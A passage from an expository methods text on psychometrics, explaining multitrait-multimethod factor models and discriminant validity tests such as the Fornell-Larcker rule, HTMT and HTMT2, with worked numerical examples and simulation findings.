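Early critics objected that the four criteria didn't measure how well a matrix met them or separate method variance from random error. Schmitt and Stults (1986), in *Methodology Review*, recommend factor models, which address both problems. These models represent each score as the sum of a trait part, a method part and random error. Fitting them to the whole matrix gives an estimate of how large each part is.

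Suppose the trait accounts for 49% of the variance in every measure, the method for 25% and error for 26%. Also suppose that the traits correlate at .40 and the methods are independent.

- Measures that share only a trait correlate .49.
- Measures that share only a method correlate .45, of which .25 comes from the method and .20 (.40 × .49) from the overlap between the traits.
- Measures that share neither correlate .20.

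In a factor model fitted to all three values, the trait accounts for almost twice as much variance as the method. Comparing only .49 with .45 would suggest that trait and method matter about equally.

The model closest to the original idea has a factor for every trait and every method, and allows traits to correlate with traits and methods with methods. The software often fails to converge on a solution for this model, or produces an impossible one, such as a negative variance. Marsh and Bailey (1991), in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, fitted the model to 255 real matrices and 180 simulated ones. They got a proper solution for only 24% of the real matrices and 22% of the simulated ones.

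One reason is that a small matrix contains little information. With three traits and three methods, the model must estimate six factors from nine measures. If traits may also correlate with methods, there are 42 unknowns and only 45 distinct entries in the matrix, counting the diagonal. *Rank-deficiencies in a reduced information latent variable model* (2019) attributes such failures to rank deficiencies, which can arise even in a correct model when several unknowns can change together without affecting the fit. Marsh and Bailey had much more success with seven traits and four methods. The model also assumes that each method has a single effect, whereas answers to a questionnaire might reflect both flattery and a habit of agreeing. When Marsh and Bailey simulated methods with more than one effect, the model almost always failed.

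A popular alternative, the correlated uniqueness model, drops the method factors and lets whatever the traits leave unexplained correlate freely among measures that share a method. It gave proper solutions for 99% of Marsh and Bailey's real matrices and 96% of the simulated ones. However, it assumes that different methods have no bias in common. If the method factors in the example above correlated .40, the same-trait correlation would rise from .49 to .59, and this model would attribute the full .59 to the trait.

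Shared bias can be large. Philip Vernon analysed a matrix of tests on mechanical and electrical facts, with verbal and pictorial items as the methods. He estimated that 61% of the systematic variance was common to all the tests, 21.5% was specific to the form of the items and 11.5% to their content. The 61% could reflect technical knowledge, the multiple-choice format and answer sheets that all the tests used, or differences in motivation. Campbell and Fiske conclude that nobody can interpret it without adding more varied methods and traits, and a more elaborate statistical model would not change that.

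The choice of model also depends on the kind of method. Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart (2015), in *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models*, distinguish interchangeable methods, such as randomly chosen colleagues, from structurally different ones, such as a parent and a teacher. They suspect that some estimation problems arise because researchers fit a model meant for one kind to data from the other. With structurally different raters, researchers can use one as the reference and model how the others differ from it, but the results depend on which rater they choose.

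### Testing the criteria on 18,047 students

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, avoid these problems by not modelling method factors. They estimate factor correlations from the individual items, which removes random error, and then apply the original criteria to those correlations. Their data cover 18,047 eighth-grade students in four countries. The five traits are self-concept (how good students think they are at a subject), intrinsic motivation, extrinsic motivation, aspirations and achievement. Five school subjects (mathematics, physics, chemistry, earth science and biology) take the place of methods.

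| What the two measures share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Trait only | .43 |
| Subject only | .39 |
| Neither | .15 |

Same-trait correlations were .28 higher than correlations between measures that shared neither trait nor subject, which is strong evidence that the traits are distinct. They were only .04 higher than correlations between different traits in the same subject. That difference is about eight times its standard error, but with 18,047 students even a trivial difference would be statistically significant.

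The small advantage also depends entirely on achievement, which correlated .76 on average across subjects. Among the four motivational traits alone, the same trait in different subjects correlated .35 on average, while different traits in the same subject correlated .55. For example, self-concept in physics correlated .80 with intrinsic motivation in physics but only .42 with self-concept in chemistry. Achievement scores in physics and biology, by contrast, correlated .80, so the separate subject names may be close to a jangle. However, achievement and aspirations each had only one indicator per subject, so the correction for random error is less secure for them.

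Marsh and colleagues suggest using the same approach to look for jingles and jangles among questionnaires. The instruments would take the place of the subjects, and scales with the same label should correlate more highly across instruments than scales with different labels.

### When one researcher's method is another's trait

Students who enjoy physics may well become confident in it, and a researcher who studies attitudes to physics would want to measure what their enjoyment and confidence scores have in common. A school subject is therefore not a source of bias in the way that a flattering self-description is. Maul (2013), in *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement*, points out that even ordinary method factors describe differences between people, not between methods. A factor behind scores on oral exams, for instance, could be interpreted as skill at oral presentation.

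The choice of what to call the trait can reverse a result. In Marsh and colleagues' data, self-concept in mathematics correlated .51 with self-concept in physics and .35 with extrinsic motivation in mathematics. The criterion requires the correlation between measures of the same trait to be the larger of the two. The data meet it if the trait is self-concept, but fail it if the trait is attitudes to mathematics. No data could satisfy researchers interested in each trait, because they need different correlations to be larger.

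Campbell and Fiske had shown something similar by rearranging Thorndike's subtests. They treated memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits, and social and abstract content as the methods. The correlations of .31, .48 and .47, which had counted against social intelligence, were now evidence of convergence. Comprehension and vocabulary showed some validity as traits when these correlations were compared with those between subtests that shared neither trait nor method, but memory did not.

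Those comparison correlations are the same in both arrangements. In the self-concept example, the correlation that shares neither trait nor subject is .20, lower than both the .51 and the .35. Campbell and Fiske therefore regard comparisons across methods as the most generally relevant. A high correlation between two traits within one method is much weaker evidence of a jangle. For grit and conscientiousness, most of the evidence so far comes from self-reports.

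## Discriminant validity tests and the heterotrait-monotrait ratio

Most researchers who want to show that two constructs differ have one sample of people who filled in two questionnaires on one occasion, which is not enough for a multitrait-multimethod matrix. In Rönkkö and Cho's review, the 105 articles that assessed discriminant validity contained only three uses of a technique that needs several methods. Researchers usually estimate the correlation between the two constructs from the questionnaire items instead, and then check whether it is too high.

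### The Fornell-Larcker rule

Claes Fornell and David Larcker proposed one of the most popular discriminant validity tests in 1981. Pieters, Baumgartner and Pieters (2025), in *Improving the Discriminant Validation of Multi-Item Scales*, found it in 43 of 79 articles on new scales in four marketing journals.

The rule uses each item's loading, which is the correlation between the item and the factor (the unobserved variable behind the scale). The average variance extracted (AVE) is the mean of a scale's squared loadings. Two scales pass if both AVEs are higher than the squared correlation between their factors, because a construct should share more variance with its own items than with another construct.

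Rönkkö and Cho give two examples in which this goes wrong:

| Loading of every item | AVE | Factor correlation | Squared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .72 | .52 | .75 | .56 | Fails |
| .92 | .85 | .91 | .83 | Passes |

The rule rejects two constructs that correlate .75 and accepts two that correlate .91, though most researchers would accept the first pair and worry about the second. When all the loadings are equal, it only requires the factor correlation to be lower than the loading. Random error in the items lowers their loadings but not the factor correlation, so scales with noisy items can fail even if their constructs are clearly distinct.

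Pieters and colleagues add that the noise in an average item is irrelevant, because researchers use the whole scale. Much of the noise averages out when they add up the items. For example, three items with loadings of .72 each have a reliability of .52, but their sum has a reliability of .76.

### Calculating the ratio

Jörg Henseler and two colleagues proposed the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) as a replacement in 2015. It needs only the correlations among the items:

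HTMT = average correlation between the items of A and the items of B ÷ √(average correlation within A × average correlation within B)

If scales A and B have three items each, there are three correlations within each scale and nine between them. Suppose these average .64 within A, .49 within B and .49 between the scales. HTMT divides the between-scale average by the geometric mean of the two within-scale averages, which is √(.64 × .49) = .56, so HTMT is .49 ÷ .56 = .875. This fails a cutoff of .85 but passes one of .90, the two that researchers use most often. Correlating people's total scores on the two scales would give .69, which few people would question.

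Researchers can also use HTMT to test statistically whether the constructs correlate less than perfectly. In a procedure called bootstrapping, the researcher draws perhaps 1,000 new samples from the original respondents with replacement, so some people appear several times in a sample and others not at all. Each sample gives an HTMT value, and the middle 90% of these values form a confidence interval. If the interval's upper limit is below 1, the researcher concludes that the constructs are distinct, with a 5% risk of concluding this when the true correlation is 1.

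Testing whether HTMT is below 1 is much more lenient than applying the cutoffs. Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler work through an example in *HTMT2* where the items correlate .7 on average within one scale, .4 within the other and .5 between the two. HTMT is .945, which fails both cutoffs, but the upper limit of its confidence interval is .99, so the scales pass the test against 1. In a large enough sample, even a correlation of .98 would pass.

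### Two opposite complaints about Fornell-Larcker

Henseler and colleagues tested HTMT on simulated data in which the two constructs were identical, so every method should have detected a lack of discriminant validity. They varied the loadings and used samples of 100 to 1,000 people. HTMT with a cutoff of .85 detected the problem in 99.90% of runs on average, and the bootstrap test did so in 97.01%. The Fornell-Larcker rule missed it in most conditions. In a preliminary simulation with 100 people per sample, the rule had detected identical constructs at most about 15% of the time.

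A cutoff of .85 should catch a true correlation of 1, so the 99.90% is unsurprising. Correlations of .80 to .95 are harder to judge because the right answer depends on how much overlap researchers will accept. When the loadings were high and equal, in at least 80% of runs the bootstrap test still passed constructs correlated at .95 as distinct.

The same team also analysed 10,417 responses from the American Customer Satisfaction Index. HTMT between satisfaction and perceived quality was .95, which suggests that they are one construct under two names, although marketing researchers normally treat them as separate. The pair passed both the Fornell-Larcker rule and the bootstrap test.

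Rönkkö and Cho, by contrast, argue that the Fornell-Larcker rule flags a lack of discriminant validity too often. In their simulations with 1,000 people and loadings of .8, it flagged 58% of samples when the true correlation was .80 and all of them when it was .90. With loadings of .9, .6 and .3, it flagged 99% of samples at a true correlation of only .70.

Both complaints are correct, because the two teams applied the rule to different estimates. Rönkkö and Cho used the factor correlation, as Fornell and Larcker had proposed. Henseler and colleagues used partial least squares (PLS), which replaces each construct with a weighted sum of its items. An item correlates too highly with a sum that includes it, which inflates the AVE. The sums also contain random error, which lowers the correlation between them.

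Suppose two scales measure the same construct, each with three items that have loadings of .70. In a factor model, the AVE is .49 and the squared correlation between the constructs is 1, so the scales correctly fail the test because the AVE is the smaller value. With simple sums of the items, the AVE rises to .66 and the correlation falls to .74. The squared correlation is then .55, which is below the AVE, so the scales wrongly pass.

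Researchers who don't use PLS often make a related mistake by comparing the AVE from a factor model with the squared correlation between raw scores. In the HTMT example above, the AVEs are .64 and .49 if each scale's items are equally good. The scales just pass against the squared raw correlation of .48 (.69 squared) but clearly fail against the squared factor correlation of .77. Judging a study that reports the Fornell-Larcker rule therefore requires knowing which correlation the authors squared. In either case, the factor correlation itself is more informative.

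### Unequal items and HTMT2

Rönkkö and Cho prove that HTMT is equivalent to the older correction for attenuation, with reliability estimated by standardised alpha, which is Cronbach's alpha calculated from correlations. In the example, the two alphas are .84 and .74, and dividing the observed correlation of .69 by √(.84 × .74) gives .875 again.

HTMT therefore shares that formula's assumption that all the items in a scale reflect the construct equally well. Suppose both scales have loadings of .9, .6 and .3, and the constructs correlate .90. The correlation between two items of one scale is the product of their loadings, so the three correlations within each scale are .54, .27 and .18, with an average of .33. The nine correlations between the scales average .324. HTMT is .324 ÷ .33, or .98, which makes the constructs look almost identical when their correlation is only .90.

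In 32% of Rönkkö and Cho's runs with these loadings and 1,000 people, the HTMT interval wrongly included 1, compared with 0.1% for a factor model. Larger samples made the HTMT interval less likely to contain the true value. For three-item scales, the 95% interval contained the true value of .90 in 82% of samples of 50 people but only 28% of samples of 1,000, because it narrowed around the wrong value.

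Roemer and colleagues, including Henseler, responded with HTMT2. It replaces each average with a geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers. Loadings combine by multiplication, so they cancel out exactly when geometric means are used. In the example, the geometric mean is .297 within each scale and .267 between them, so the ratio is .90, the true correlation.

In their simulations, HTMT became more biased as the loadings became less equal, while HTMT2 stayed close to the true value, apart from a slight downward bias in samples of 100. Even at their most unequal loadings (.45, .70 and .95), HTMT is only about 4% too high, which matters mainly when the ratio is near a cutoff.

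HTMT2 works only if all the item correlations are positive, and one close to zero can lower it sharply. If one of the nine correlations between the scales in the first example were .01 instead of .49, HTMT would fall from .875 to .78, but HTMT2 would fall to .57. A single odd pair of items could therefore hide the fact that two scales measure the same construct. Roemer and colleagues did not compare HTMT2 with a factor model, which also allows for unequal loadings. The main advantage of either ratio is that a reader can calculate it from a published table of item correlations.

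### Factor correlations and the choice of cutoff

Rönkkö and Cho recommend fitting a factor model to all the scales at once and reporting the 95% confidence interval for each factor correlation. They grade the result by the interval's upper limit (for a negative correlation, by the lower limit without its sign):

| Upper limit of the interval | Grade |
|---|---|
| Below .80 | No evidence of a problem |
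| .80 to just under .90 | Marginal problem |
| .90 to just under 1 | Moderate problem |
| 1 or above | Severe problem |

The estimate for grit's perseverance scale and productiveness was .94, so the upper confidence limit must be higher, and the discriminant validity problem is at least moderate.

Using the upper limit puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that two constructs are distinct, because a small sample widens the interval and so worsens the grade. That is reasonable for the author of a new scale. A critic who alleges a jangle, meaning that two differently named scales measure the same construct, should look at the lower limit instead. An interval from .60 to .95 indicates a moderate problem for the author, but it is hardly evidence that the two constructs are the same.

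The researcher can instead compare two models, one in which the software estimates the factor correlation and one in which the correlation is fixed at a chosen value, such as .90. If the estimate is below .90 and fixing the correlation raises the chi-square statistic, which measures misfit, by more than 3.84, the correlation is significantly below .90. Rönkkö and Cho found this test slightly more accurate than the interval but easier to get wrong. Most software doesn't set the factors' variances to 1 by default, and unless the researcher does so, the value being fixed is the factors' covariance, not their correlation.

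The cutoffs of .80 and .90 come from what researchers have tended to accept. Rönkkö and Cho found general agreement that correlations above .90 are a problem and that those below .80 are not. Researchers disagree about correlations from .80 to .90. One team accepted self-esteem and optimism as distinct at a corrected correlation of .83, while Credé and colleagues criticised grit as redundant with conscientiousness at .84.

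Pieters and colleagues regard all fixed cutoffs below 1 as arbitrary and think simulations can't justify them. The .85 cutoff recommended in a 2016 simulation study was based on the prior assumption that a correlation of .75 was acceptable and one of .90 was not. They also see little reason to report HTMT when a factor model already provides the correlation.

In their own procedure, the factor correlation must first be significantly below 1, and then significantly below the square root of each scale's reliability, which is the correlation between the construct and its own scale. In the worked HTMT example, these square roots are .92 and .86, so the correlation of .875 is below only the first.

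This corrects the Fornell-Larcker rule's use of single items, but the result still depends on how reliable the scales are. When Pieters and colleagues reanalysed published data, two scales with reliabilities of .91 and .95 passed both steps with a factor correlation of .89. Another pair, with reliabilities of .73 and .72, failed the second step with a correlation of .86. Perseverance and productiveness also fail the second step, but with a large sample and reliabilities of .90 they would pass at the same correlation of .94. Researchers could raise the reliabilities to that level by adding similar items, which would not make the constructs more distinct. Rönkkö and Cho's grades are arbitrary, but they depend on the correlation that researchers want to know. It is probably best to report that correlation with its confidence interval, whichever cutoff one prefers.

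### Bias that the items share

HTMT is based on the multitrait-multimethod matrix and treats each item as a separate method. By Campbell and Fiske's standards, though, items that the same person answers in one questionnaire share a single method.

Suppose that two constructs correlate .50, and that each item's construct accounts for 40% of its variance and a habit of flattering self-description for 20%. Items within a scale then correlate .60 (.40 + .20), and items from different scales correlate .40 (.50 × .40 + .20). HTMT is therefore .67 (.40 / .60) instead of .50. A factor model gives the same .67 and fits the data perfectly, so researchers could detect the bias only by adding a second method of measurement.

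A factor model helps when bias affects some items differently from others. Pieters and colleagues simulated two constructs with a true correlation of .80 and added a wording effect that pushed half the items in each scale up and the other half down. HTMT2 was .871. A factor model that ignored the effect gave .850, but its poor fit showed that the model was misspecified, and adding a factor for wording brought the estimate back to .80.

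The same is true of items that reflect both constructs. In Rönkkö and Cho's simulations, HTMT and a simple factor model both estimated a true correlation of .70 as about .88 when two-thirds of one scale's items also reflected the other construct. A factor model that allowed for the overlap gave an average estimate of .69.

### Reading high and low values

A high value is therefore only a possible sign of a jangle, where two measures with different names capture one construct. Rönkkö and Cho suggest checking first whether the definitions of the two constructs overlap, then whether the factor model fits, and finally whether the sample produced the high value. For example, hair colour and gender would be impossible to tell apart in a sample of blond men and dark-haired women.

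Low HTMT values can also mislead. Rönkkö and Cho imagine two thermometers, one of which works only above freezing and the other only below. Each shows zero when the temperature is outside its range. Both measure temperature, but their readings correlate only about .45. Happiness and sadness scales may have the same problem if they cover opposite ends of a single dimension of mood. In that case, a researcher who relied on HTMT would declare the constructs distinct and fail to detect the jangle fallacy.

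None of these tests establishes that a scale measures the construct it is named after. If two scales share a name, a low value would be a warning that they measure different things, as with the two reading tests. But a value near 1 would show only that they measure the same thing. Two "extroversion" scales with questions about speaking loudly would agree very well, whether or not they measured extroversion.

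### Deleting items to pass

Researchers whose scales fail a discriminant validity test can often get them to pass by removing items. Henseler and colleagues list this as a possible remedy, but warn that deleting items on statistical grounds alone can leave part of the construct unmeasured.

Dropping a single item can change the result. In the worked example, suppose that scale B's three items have average correlations of .55, .50 and .42 with the items of scale A. Dropping the first item lowers the average correlation between the scales from .49 to .46. If the average correlation within B stays the same, HTMT falls from .875 to .82, below the stricter cutoff.

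Some of that improvement may be due to chance, because the researcher used the same data to choose the item and to test the shorter scale. Testing the scale on a new sample would show how much of the improvement is real. The deleted item may also be central to the construct. Removing "I am a hard worker" from the perseverance scale would probably lower its correlation with productiveness, but hard work is a large part of what Duckworth and colleagues mean by perseverance. If the shortened scale kept its old name, deleting the item to avoid a jangle fallacy could create a jingle fallacy, because researchers would have two different scales called "perseverance".
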